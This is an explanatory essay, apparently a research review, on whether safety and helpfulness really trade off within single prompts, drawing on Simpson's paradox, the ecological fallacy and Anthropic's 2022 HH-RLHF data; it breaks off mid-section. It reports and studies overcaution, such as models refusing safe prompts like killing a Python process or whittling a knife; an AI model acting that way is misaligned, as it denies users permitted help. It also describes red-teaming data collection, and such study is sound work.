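# Does the trade-off between safety and helpfulness hold within single prompts?

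## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Companies that turn language models into assistants train them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness means doing well what the user asks. Harmlessness covers not assisting crimes, not injuring anyone and not producing abuse. Models that score higher on one goal often score lower on the other, and researchers usually read this as a conflict between two values. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that the two "often stand in opposition to each other". Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, start from the same reading and look for the conflict among the neurons of trained models. However, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as an open debate and cite one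 study in which the two goals rise together.

Much of the evidence consists of correlations, and a correlation depends on what counts as one data point. Hospitals with more doctors per bed might well have higher death rates because they take the sickest patients, even if no doctor makes any patient worse. Similarly, a negative correlation between safety and helpfulness over a thousand requests to a language model does not show whether any single request forced a choice between helping and avoiding harm.

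### Three requests, nine responses

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, discusses three requests that are useful examples here. "How do I whittle a knife?" is benign. "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" is ambiguous, because Anthropic imagines 1,000 different users sending it, most of them curious or worried about safety and a few with bad intentions. "How do I whittle a knife so that I can kill my sister?" is clearly harmful.

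Each request is a *prompt*. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and each sampled response is a *rollout*. The table gives three possible rollouts for each prompt, with invented scores. The scales come from *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which rates helpfulness from 1 to 4 without regard to safety, and the severity of harm from 0 to 3. The table reverses the harm scale, so 3 means harmless.

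| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittling a knife | Choice of wood, grip and cuts, step by step | 4 | 3 |
| | A vague paragraph about patience | 2 | 3 |
| | A refusal, on the ground that knives are weapons | 1 | 3 |
| Dangerous gas | A refusal | 1 | 3 |
| | Which products never to mix, and why | 4 | 3 |
| | A recipe with quantities | 4 | 1 |
| Knife to kill a sister | A flat refusal | 1 | 3 |
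| | A refusal that takes up the threat and points to help | 2 | 3 |
| | Whittling instructions | 4 | 0 |

Every response to the benign prompt is harmless. Since harmlessness does not vary, we can't compute its correlation with helpfulness, and refusing makes the response less helpful without making it any safer.

On the gas question, the correlation between the scores across the three responses is −0.5, which looks like a trade-off. Yet the list of products never to mix scores at least as high as the other two responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model that could produce it every time would not have to give up one for the other. Only the third prompt, where the correlation is −0.94, leaves a choice between the two, because the instructions score highest on helpfulness, the refusals score highest on harmlessness, and no response in the table scores highest on both. This is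 a *value conflict*, which occurs when no achievable response to a prompt is best on both scores. The word "achievable" matters because a better response that nobody has written yet could always remove the conflict.

The correlation across all nine responses, ignoring which prompt each one answers, is −0.56. This *pooled correlation* doesn't show that safety and helpfulness are unrelated in one prompt, that the trade-off is easy to avoid in another, and that the third poses a real dilemma.

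A weaker notion of conflict is common in the literature and is easily mistaken for the stronger one. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a preference conflict as a case where two responses to a prompt are each better for a different goal. By that definition, 53.83% of the pairs they examined in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, are in conflict. The refusal and the recipe for the gas question would also be such a pair. But a conflict between two responses doesn't rule out a third that is better than both, and Li and colleagues propose generating one.

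Whether safety and helpfulness conflict also depends on how helpfulness is scored. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a helpfulness score that is high if a response either does the task or supports the user's underlying well-being, for instance by explaining a refusal and offering alternatives. A generous enough version of this score could give the second refusal to the would-be murderer full marks, which would remove the value conflict by definition. The paper's separate evaluation rubric is stricter, giving a hard refusal 1 and a response that offers only safety education or general guidance 2.

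### Scorers, policies and frontiers

Human judgments are too slow and expensive for training at scale, so developers use a *reward model*, which is trained on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Some papers call it a "preference model." Tanwar and Atanasova trained some reward models only on helpfulness judgments and others only on harmlessness judgments. In one of their examples, a request for an email address, the harmlessness model scores a refusal higher, while the helpfulness model scores the informative answer higher.

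A *policy* is the assistant itself, described as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense when it calls Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". Claude's probability of giving any particular answer to the gas question is the same for all 1,000 senders, whether they are curious or malicious.

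A *Pareto frontier* is the set of options, whether responses or policies, that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one, which is the definition *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives for policies. For the gas question, the frontier is a single response. For the sister prompt, it has two, the refusal that points to help and the whittling instructions. The flat refusal is not on it because it is no safer than the refusal that points to help and is less useful.

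Papers define the term "frontier" over different objects. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines a separate frontier for each prompt, over the samples possible for that prompt. *VC-Soup* (2026) defines it over models, each scored by its expected reward across the distribution of prompts. A downward-sloping frontier over models is therefore weak evidence about individual prompts. It could come from a few prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict sharply, or from models that each handle different prompts badly.

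### Four levels

The narrowest test for a negative correlation between safety and helpfulness compares *rollouts of one prompt*, which are a model's separate attempts at the same request. A negative correlation there would mean that the model's more helpful attempts tend to be its more harmful ones. The *within-prompt correlation* combines many prompts by subtracting each prompt's average safety and helpfulness scores from those of its rollouts, then correlating the differences. This keeps differences between the prompts' averages from affecting the result.

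Work on other topics shows that such measurements are feasible. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) draws many rollouts for each prompt, correlates their length with a measure of the model's uncertainty per token, and then averages the correlations across prompts. Yuan and colleagues sampled four completions for each of roughly 9,000 prompts and graded each completion separately. Their data would allow a similar analysis for safety, but they report averages by type of user intent.

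One level up, each data point is a *prompt*, with the average scores of its responses. A negative *between-prompt correlation* would mean that prompts that get more helpful responses also get more harmful ones. But the prompts may differ in other ways. Uppaal and colleagues point out that if malicious and benign prompts are drawn independently, the malicious ones may be more technical and the benign ones easier. So they built 115 sets of three prompts, keeping the underlying task fixed within each set and changing only the apparent intent, from benign to ambiguous to malicious. This removes much of the confounding by topic, but comparing average scores across the three prompts still doesn't show what alternative responses were available for any one of them.

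At the level of *datasets*, a negative correlation would mean that collections of judgments that favour helpful behaviour disfavour harmless behaviour. For example, a reward model trained on one collection may do badly on the other (Bai and colleagues found accuracy well below chance). Two datasets can differ in their prompts, annotators and annotator instructions all at once, so a correlation at this level has more possible causes than one at the other levels.

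Finally, each data point can be a *model or training run*, averaged over a whole test set. A negative correlation would mean that more helpful models do more harm. Benchmarks mostly report this level, and their results are inconsistent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often 21 models refuse safe requests with how often they comply with harmful ones. The correlation is −0.032, practically zero. It would be clearly negative if the models differed only in how cautious they were, because those that refused more safe requests would also comply less with harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) likewise reports no significant relation across 72 models. Within families of related models, however, the more conservative versions did refuse more harmless instructions, so comparisons across all models and comparisons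 within a family are separate levels.

The sharpest contrast comes from agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models for safety, for helpfulness or for both, in various orders, and scored the results on simulated tasks. Training configurations that scored higher on safety tended to score lower on helpfulness, and a linear fit had an R² of 0.77, meaning that either score accounted for most of the variation in the other. Across the individual task records collected as training data, R² was 0.01. The two figures come from different sets of runs, and the second pools all tasks, so it is not a within-prompt correlation either. Still, it would have been badly wrong to infer the behaviour of single attempts from the trend across training configurations.

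### What "artifact" could mean

People naturally respond to results like Plaut's by calling the trade-off an artifact. But those who argue over that word conflate three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The correlation could be an artifact of pooling different prompts. Suppose a test set contains chemistry questions and requests for poems. The model answers the chemistry questions well, but the grader takes a point off harmlessness for any mention of a toxic substance. The poems are bad but harmless. A pooled covariance is the sum of a part between prompts and a part within them, and here the negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness comes entirely from the part between prompts. There is no trade-off, because the developer can improve the poems without reducing safety, and the grader can drop the unwarranted deduction without reducing helpfulness.

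The correlation could also be real but arise because one policy serves many prompts. A crude model might react only to the word "knife", giving whittling instructions with probability *p*, whoever asks, and otherwise refusing flatly. Its expected helpfulness on the benign knife prompt is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Its expected harmlessness on the murderous one is 0*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 3*p*. The two always add up to 4, so a developer who can only adjust *p* must trade one for the other. A model that uses the whole sentence to tell the prompts apart can help with the first and refuse the second, scoring 4 and 3.

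Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, observed something close to this in real models. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, such as one about killing a person. When they gave Mistral-7B a standing instruction to behave safely, it complied less with the unsafe prompts, but its outright refusals of safe ones rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. So how much helpfulness a model gave up for safety depended on how well it could tell the prompts apart. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

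A correlation that vanishes inside groups can thus still have a real cause. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, give an example unrelated to harm. They altered the written reasoning that models produce before answering a question, and checked whether the answer changed. Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language they relied on it no more for their less confident answers than for the others. The researchers' explanation for the difference between languages is that models were trained on less text in some languages and can recall fewer facts in them.

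The remaining claim is that the correlation reflects *conflict inside prompts*, as in the sister example. If this is true, the correlation is not an artifact. But a negative within-prompt correlation is not enough to establish this claim, as we saw with the gas question, because it describes the responses a model happened to give, while value conflict concerns the best responses it could give.

### What depends on the answer

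If the trade-off is arithmetic, or comes from a policy that cannot tell prompts apart, then better data and better responses could improve both scores, and there is some evidence that they do. When Li and colleagues trained models on responses that beat both members of a conflicting pair, average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails rose by 2.1 and 3.0, respectively. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse, and the other to help as far as safety allowed. The second was about as safe on malicious prompts and scored more than a point higher on the four-point helpfulness rubric. Part of that gain is credit for politer and more informative refusals, which are worth having but don't give malicious users what they wanted.

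The type of response matters more than how cautious it is, at least on the ambiguous prompts that Uppaal and colleagues studied. High-level, non-procedural answers were less helpful than direct answers and no safer. Graders found 58% of them unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. The figure was 19% when the model recast the request as a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task.

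If safety and helpfulness conflict within a single prompt, more data will not remove the conflict, and someone has to choose between them. Huang and colleagues propose ranking the goals explicitly and adjusting the ranking to the setting and the user. For the sister prompt, Anthropic has decided that Claude should withhold the whittling instructions, though it may address the stated intention to kill.

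Plaut's agents show that models can fail to learn a better response even when one exists. His data contained simple strategies that were both safe and helpful, in which the agent used the tools to gather information, then gave the user clear options without taking direct action. Models trained on both goals at once did not learn these strategies and fell on the same downward line as the rest.

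## How a correlation between groups can differ from the one within them

Governments often publish statistics by district rather than by person, so social scientists had to deal with the difference between group-level and individual-level correlations long before chatbots were evaluated. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson pointed to well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that had correlated percentages for whole areas. The researchers wanted to learn about the people living there and used area data only because they had no data on individuals. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compute such correlations both by area and by person.

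### Foreign birth and illiteracy in 1930

The census counted 13.2 million people aged ten or over who were born abroad, and 1.3 million of them were illiterate. Of the 84.1 million born in the United States, 2.6 million were. The rates are 9.9% and 3.1%, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across persons is +0.118. Robinson then treated each state as one data point, with its percentage of foreign-born residents and its percentage of illiterate ones. This correlation was −0.526. Across the nine regions into which the Census Bureau divides the country, it was −0.619. So immigrants were three times as likely as natives to be illiterate, yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure for states is −0.46, which doesn't affect his argument.)

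The sign reversed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were more literate. In one invented state, 30% of residents are immigrants, and 8% of the immigrants and 1% of the natives are illiterate, which makes 3.1% overall. In another, only 2% are immigrants, and 12% of the immigrants and 8% of the natives are illiterate, which makes 8.1% overall. Immigrants have a higher illiteracy rate than natives in both states, but the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy overall because far fewer of its natives are illiterate.

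In Robinson's other example, race and illiteracy, the correlation kept the same sign but was stronger between larger groups. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across regions. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between people in the same area, so a weak correlation across individuals can become nearly perfect across areas. The warning about such differences is older than Robinson's 1950 paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace it to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike.

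Group averages only loosely constrain the relation among individuals. Among New Englanders aged ten or over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The regional correlation uses only these two totals, which are compatible with any number of illiterate Black New Englanders from zero to 76,000. The actual number was about 4,000. Similarly, if a benchmark publishes only the average helpfulness and harmlessness for each prompt, readers can't tell how the two are related among responses to the same prompt.

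### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

Individual records can also mislead when they are pooled across groups. For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. About 44% of the men and 35% of the women were admitted, according to the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) found that, of 85 departments, four had a significant bias against women and six had a significant bias against men. After they accounted for which departments people had applied to, they found a small overall bias in favour of women.

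These are the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

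Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, adjusted for the difference in where men and women applied. They averaged each sex's admission rates across the six departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The adjusted rate was 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point gap comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, and the differences in the other five departments practically cancel out. The adjusted rates are therefore good evidence that the 15-point gap against women came from which departments they applied to, but much weaker evidence that the departments in general favoured women.

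### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The *ecological fallacy*, which Hanan Selvin named in 1958, is the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. People often use the term interchangeably with *Simpson's paradox*, which is a pattern in data rather than a mistake. In Simpson's paradox, an association in the pooled data vanishes or reverses inside every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) also counts cases where the subgroups have an association and the pooled data have none.

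Robinson's data on immigrants can lead to the ecological fallacy, but they aren't a case of Simpson's paradox. The state percentages alone give the correlation the wrong sign, while the pooled records of 97 million people give it the right one. At Berkeley, the pooled records are misleading, though it isn't a perfect case of the paradox by the strict definition, since departments C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates. In research on language models, correlating the average scores of prompts can lead to the ecological fallacy, and putting every rollout of every prompt into one scatterplot can lead to Simpson's paradox.

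The Berkeley figures could reverse only because men and women applied to different departments. A comparison of two models cannot reverse in this way if researchers draw the same number of rollouts from each model for every prompt. The overall difference in harmlessness is then the average of the differences on each prompt, so a model that is safer on every prompt must be safer overall. A correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness can still reverse, because researchers cannot arrange beforehand to give every prompt the same mix of helpfulness scores.

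*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) describes the converse of the ecological fallacy, the "individualistic fallacy" of inferring a relation among groups from one among individuals. The paper reanalyses the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates variation among persons and among states separately. The mix of immigrants, Black people and native whites in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. States with Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools by race, had much more illiteracy, especially among Black people. Allowing for differences between states also considerably weakened the individual-level associations.

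According to Harvard Medical School's account of this work, the team did not dispute Robinson's calculations. They objected that many of his readers came to distrust group-level data in general. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* uses the term "individualistic primacy" for the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth. Such associations are not always closer. For example, a law that covers a whole state doesn't vary within it, so estimating the law's effect requires comparing states. Similarly, all rollouts of one model come after the same safety training, so comparing them with each other can't show what that training changed.

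### Splitting the covariance

A short piece of algebra connects the levels. Let *x* be the helpfulness score of a rollout and *y* its harmlessness score. Write *x̄* and *ȳ* for the averages over all rollouts, and *x̄*ₚ and *ȳ*ₚ for the averages over the rollouts of one prompt *p*. The distance of a rollout from the overall average has two parts, the distance of its prompt from the overall average and its own distance from its prompt's average:

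*x* − *x̄* = (*x̄*ₚ − *x̄*) + (*x* − *x̄*ₚ)

*y* − *ȳ* = (*ȳ*ₚ − *ȳ*) + (*y* − *ȳ*ₚ)

The covariance of *x* and *y* is the average of (*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) over all rollouts. Multiplying out the right-hand sides gives four products, two of which mix the levels. One of these is (*x̄*ₚ − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*ₚ). Its first factor is the same for every rollout of a prompt, and its second factor adds up to zero over those rollouts, because distances from an average always do. So this product adds up to zero for each prompt, and so does the other mixed one. What remains is

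Cov(*x*, *y*) = average of (*x̄*ₚ − *x̄*)(*ȳ*ₚ − *ȳ*) + average of (*x* − *x̄*ₚ)(*y* − *ȳ*ₚ)

The total covariance is therefore the covariance of the prompt averages plus the average covariance within prompts. Prompts with more rollouts count for more in both terms. The two terms can have different signs.

Correlations don't add up so neatly, because each one is a covariance divided by a different pair of standard deviations. Let *η*ₓ² be the share of the variance in helpfulness that lies between prompts, and *η*ᵧ² the same share for harmlessness. Then

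*r*(pooled) = *η*ₓ*η*ᵧ · *r*(between) + √(1 − *η*ₓ²) √(1 − *η*ᵧ²) · *r*(within)

Robinson published this relation for people and areas, rearranged to give the correlation between areas. When a test set mixes very different prompts, most of the variance lies between prompts, so the pooled correlation is close to the between-prompt correlation, whatever the correlation within prompts. Researchers could therefore change the pooled correlation a good deal by changing the prompts, even if they kept the same model.

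The formula also shows that Robinson was wrong to think that correlations within areas are never larger than the correlation in the whole population. He inferred from this that correlations between areas generally exaggerate. In his own figures for immigrants, the pooled correlation was +0.118 and the correlation between regions was negative, so the correlation within regions must have been larger than 0.118 to make up the difference.

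### A worked example

Suppose a model answers each of three prompts (A, B and C) three times, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 10, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Prompt A might be one of the chemistry questions from the earlier pooling example, and prompt C might be one of the requests for poems.

| Prompt | Rollouts | Average | Distance from overall average (5, 7) | Product |
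|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 4), (8, 5), (9, 6) | (8, 5) | (+3, −2) | −6 |
| B | (4, 6), (5, 7), (6, 8) | (5, 7) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C | (1, 8), (2, 9), (3, 10) | (2, 9) | (−3, +2) | −6 |

The covariance of the prompt averages is (−6 + 0 − 6)/3 = −4. Within each prompt, the rollouts differ from their average by (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (+1, +1), so their covariance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The total covariance is −4 + 2/3 = −10/3. Computing it directly from the nine rollouts gives the same answer, since the products of their deviations from the overall average add up to −30, and −30/9 = −10/3.

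For the correlations we also need variances, which split in the same way. Helpfulness has a variance of 6 between prompts and 2/3 within them, or 20/3 in total. Harmlessness has 8/3 between and 2/3 within, or 10/3 in total. This gives:

- between prompts, −4 / √(6 × 8/3) = −4/4 = −1
- within prompts, (2/3) / √(2/3 × 2/3) = +1
- pooled, (−10/3) / √(20/3 × 10/3) = −0.71

Helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −1 between prompts and +1 among the rollouts of any one prompt. The pooled correlation is close to the between-prompt one because 90% of the variance in helpfulness and 80% of the variance in harmlessness lie between prompts. The formula above therefore gives the between-prompt correlation a weight of 0.85 and the within-prompt correlation a weight of 0.14.

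Keeping the best rollout for each prompt would raise both averages by one point, from 5 and 7 to 6 and 8. A developer who fitted a straight line to the nine points would instead conclude that each extra point of helpfulness lowers harmlessness by half a point.

Reversing the harmlessness scores within each prompt gives A the scores (7, 6), (8, 5), (9, 4), and changes B and C in the same way. The prompt averages stay the same, so the between-prompt correlation is still −1. But the within-prompt correlation is now −1 as well, and every gain in helpfulness comes with an equal loss of harmlessness. The pooled correlation only moves from −0.71 to −0.99. Anyone who saw either pooled figure alone would probably report a strong trade-off, although across the model's attempts at each prompt, helpfulness and harmlessness rise together in the first case and trade off only in the second.

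### Which level answers the question

The algebra holds for any way of grouping the data, so it gives no reason to treat the within-prompt correlation as the true one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that choosing between the correlations requires information about what causes what.

His point is clearest in numbers that Edward Simpson used in 1951, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a medical trial. Half the patients recovered whether they were treated (20 of 40) or not (6 of 12), so the treatment seemed to make no difference. But 61% of treated men recovered, compared with 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women recovered, compared with 40% of untreated women. Women recovered less often than men and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones, which lowered the treated group's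 overall recovery rate. The treatment can't have changed anyone's sex, so the separate figures, which favour the treatment, are the right ones to use.

The same numbers can lead to a different conclusion if the groups are patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after the treatment, instead of men and women. If the treatment raises blood pressure, it moves patients into the group that recovers less often, and this harm cancels the benefit seen within each group. The pooled figures are then right, and the treatment is useless. A doctor could not tell from the table alone which case applied.

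Pearl's rule for such cases is the *back-door criterion*. To estimate the effect of one thing on another, we should compare within groups if the grouping variable is not an effect of the supposed cause and holding it fixed blocks every path by which something else could produce the association. In the medical example, sex meets both conditions but blood pressure does not.

At Berkeley, an applicant's sex probably influenced which department they chose, so department is like blood pressure here. Comparisons within departments can help show whether admissions committees treated men and women differently. The pooled gap is relevant to the broader question of how being a woman affected the chance of admission by any route, including whatever led women to apply to crowded departments. The World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox* likewise concludes that either reading of the Berkeley figures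 can be correct, depending on the causal structure behind them.

For language models, the prompt usually comes first and influences both scores, which is a good reason to compare responses within prompts when asking how the model should answer a given request. Even within a prompt, neither score causes the other. Both are grades for the same text, which is what a developer can change.

Other decisions depend on differences between prompts. If the company in the worked example blocked prompt A, average harmlessness would rise from 7 to 8 and average helpfulness would fall from 5 to 3.5. This is a trade-off even though the two scores rise together within every prompt, because the company is choosing among prompts rather than responses.

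The model can also change the mix of prompts. Pearl cites a theorem that an action which makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for average scores, but in practice the relative sizes can change. Suppose the developer keeps only the best rollouts, which raises harmlessness by one point on every prompt, and users like the chemistry answers so much that A grows from a third of all requests to 80%, with B and C at 10% each. Average harmlessness is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.6, down from 7. In a long conversation, the mix could shift like this within minutes, since each answer influences what the user asks next. A study that compared two models only on identical later messages would miss any harm a model did by encouraging worse requests.

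Finer grouping doesn't necessarily give a more accurate answer either. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades when compared with students of the same age, and higher grades again when compared with students of the same age and parental income. Splitting each prompt's rollouts further, for example by length, could also reverse the correlation again. Selecting data by their scores can create correlations between otherwise unrelated quantities, which matters for rankings of models. Pearl gives the example of two independent coins, whose outcomes become related once we know that at least one came up tails.

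Pearl reserves the word "paradox" for reversals that people interpret causally and calls the bare arithmetic "Simpson's reversal". The philosophers Dong, Cai and Zhao think the distinction is good but find it "somewhat ad hoc" to make the paradox causal by definition. This disagreement is about terminology and doesn't affect which comparison a doctor or a developer should use.

### Reasoning in eight languages

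The study by Resck and colleagues has the same structure, with languages as the groups. It found that models relied more on their written reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Four language models answered the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. In one test, the researchers replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. A large fall means that the answer depended on the reasoning, which researchers in this area call "faithfulness".

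They then compared this fall with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it had given its answer before the change. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the correlation was −0.97 across the eight languages' averages but −0.01 across the answers within a language.

Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox, but they point out that a real cause acting on whole languages should produce this pattern. The cause they propose is that models can recall fewer facts in languages with little training text. The altered word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which fits this explanation. Among the affected answers, the effect was not significantly larger in languages with less text.

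The −0.97 comes from the setting in which confidence explained the most. Across all 216 combinations of measures and question types that Resck and colleagues tried, the average size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. Some of that gap could be due to chance, because eight pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have an average correlation of about 0.31 in size. A correlation of −0.97 is far too strong to dismiss as chance, so a cause at the level of languages is plausible. That cause is harder to identify, because languages with little training text also differ from English in script, in family and in how models break up their words. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that eight languages are too few to separate these influences.

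## Anthropic's 2022 data: helpfulness and harmlessness collected on different prompts

The data behind many claims about safety and helpfulness comes from two groups of conversations, whereas the groups in the study of written reasoning were languages. Bai and colleagues collected human judgements of helpfulness in one group and of harmlessness in the other, and used both to train an assistant at Anthropic. The company published the data as HH-RLHF, and Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

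### Two tasks for crowdworkers

For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a language model for advice, information or help with a piece of writing. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the one that was more helpful and honest. For the harmlessness data, they did *red-teaming*, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to make the model help with something like a bank robbery or use abusive language, and picked the more harmful of the two replies. In both tasks the conversation continued from the chosen reply, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better and red-teaming conversations worse.

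Bai and colleagues did not define helpfulness or harmlessness and let the workers use their intuition. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. The team dropped every comparison in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the data contain no ties. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

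| Conversation | Which reply is more helpful? | Which reply is more harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Workers judged this | Nobody judged this |
| Red-teaming | Nobody judged this | Workers judged this |

Nobody can compute a within-prompt correlation between the two human judgements from such data, because no pair of replies has both. (Some later datasets, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, do have both judgements on the same pair.)

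### Training on one set and testing on the other

To measure the tension between the goals, the team trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tested each model on new comparisons of both kinds. Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance (50%) at picking the better reply in comparisons of the other kind. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

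In a related experiment, the team kept all the data and changed how much each kind counted. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the workers' choices. Here it was

*L*(total) = *L*(helpfulness) + *λ* · *L*(harmlessness)

with the weight *λ* set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising *λ* from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Average accuracy over the two test sets was better with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1, probably because there were about twice as many helpfulness comparisons to begin with.

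Bai and colleagues took the below-chance results as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are anti-correlated objectives. They expected this because avoiding harm often limits how much a model can help.

### What "worse than chance" means here

Each test item is a pair of replies in one conversation, and the reward model only has to rank the two. A tendency for some prompts to get more helpful and more harmful replies than others therefore can't affect the result.

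We can convert the accuracy into a correlation. For each pair of replies, we randomly call one A and the other B. We score the worker's judgment +1 if they judged A less harmful and −1 if they judged B less harmful, and score the reward model's choice +1 for A and −1 for B. If the model's accuracy is *a*, the product of the two scores is +1 with probability *a* and −1 with probability 1 − *a*, so their correlation is 2*a* − 1. A hypothetical accuracy of 30% would give a correlation of −0.4 among replies to the same prompt.

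However, this correlation is between a person's judgement and a model's extrapolation. For the red-teaming conversations, a person judged harmlessness and a model scored helpfulness, but the model's training included human judgements of helpfulness only for ordinary conversations. For the ordinary conversations it's the other way round, and the two extrapolations aren't equally trustworthy.

The helpfulness scores on red-teaming prompts are probably right much of the time. If someone asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, a reply that names a suitable app does more of what the user wants than a refusal does. Most people judging helpfulness alone would presumably agree.

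An experiment in Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), relies on the same kind of extrapolation. A model answered red-teaming prompts, then criticised and rewrote its own answers several times. With each rewrite, the average score from a harmlessness reward model rose and the average score from a helpfulness reward model fell. Every rewrite answered the same prompts, so this is a comparison within prompts, and it suggests that safer answers to these prompts were less helpful in the narrow sense. The evidence is only suggestive, because no person rated the helpfulness of the rewrites, and such rewriting is only one way to make an answer safer.

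The harmlessness scores on ordinary prompts are much harder to believe. Two answers to a question about cooking squash may differ a lot in helpfulness, but usually neither harms anyone, so a person comparing their harmlessness would call it a tie. A reward model gives each answer a number, and one number is nearly always higher. A model trained only on red-teaming conversations may well have learned to score less forthcoming replies as safer, and it will then score answers about cooking squash the same way.

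Tanwar and Atanasova tested this kind of generalisation on response pairs made from XSTest, which contains safe prompts that look dangerous and unsafe prompts that contrast with them. They trained reward models on one or both halves of HH-RLHF. The models trained only on harmlessness correctly scored the refusal higher on 99% of the unsafe prompts, but scored the proper answer higher on only 6% of the safe ones. Models trained only on helpfulness did nearly the opposite, scoring the refusal higher on 12% of the unsafe prompts and the proper answer higher on 91% of the safe ones. The two kinds of model therefore disagreed about most of the safe prompts, even though there is no reason for helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict on a question about killing a Python process.

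The same thing happened with instructions that don't look dangerous. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the harmlessness-only models gave the better answer the higher score in only 18% of pairs. A harmlessness model's below-chance score on helpfulness data therefore mostly reflects what it learned from its own data, and is weak evidence of whether being helpful does any harm.

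### Classifying the prompt before scoring the reply

Bai and colleagues suggested that one reward model might do well on both kinds of data by first classifying the conversation as ordinary or red-teaming, then scoring the reply for helpfulness or harmlessness accordingly.

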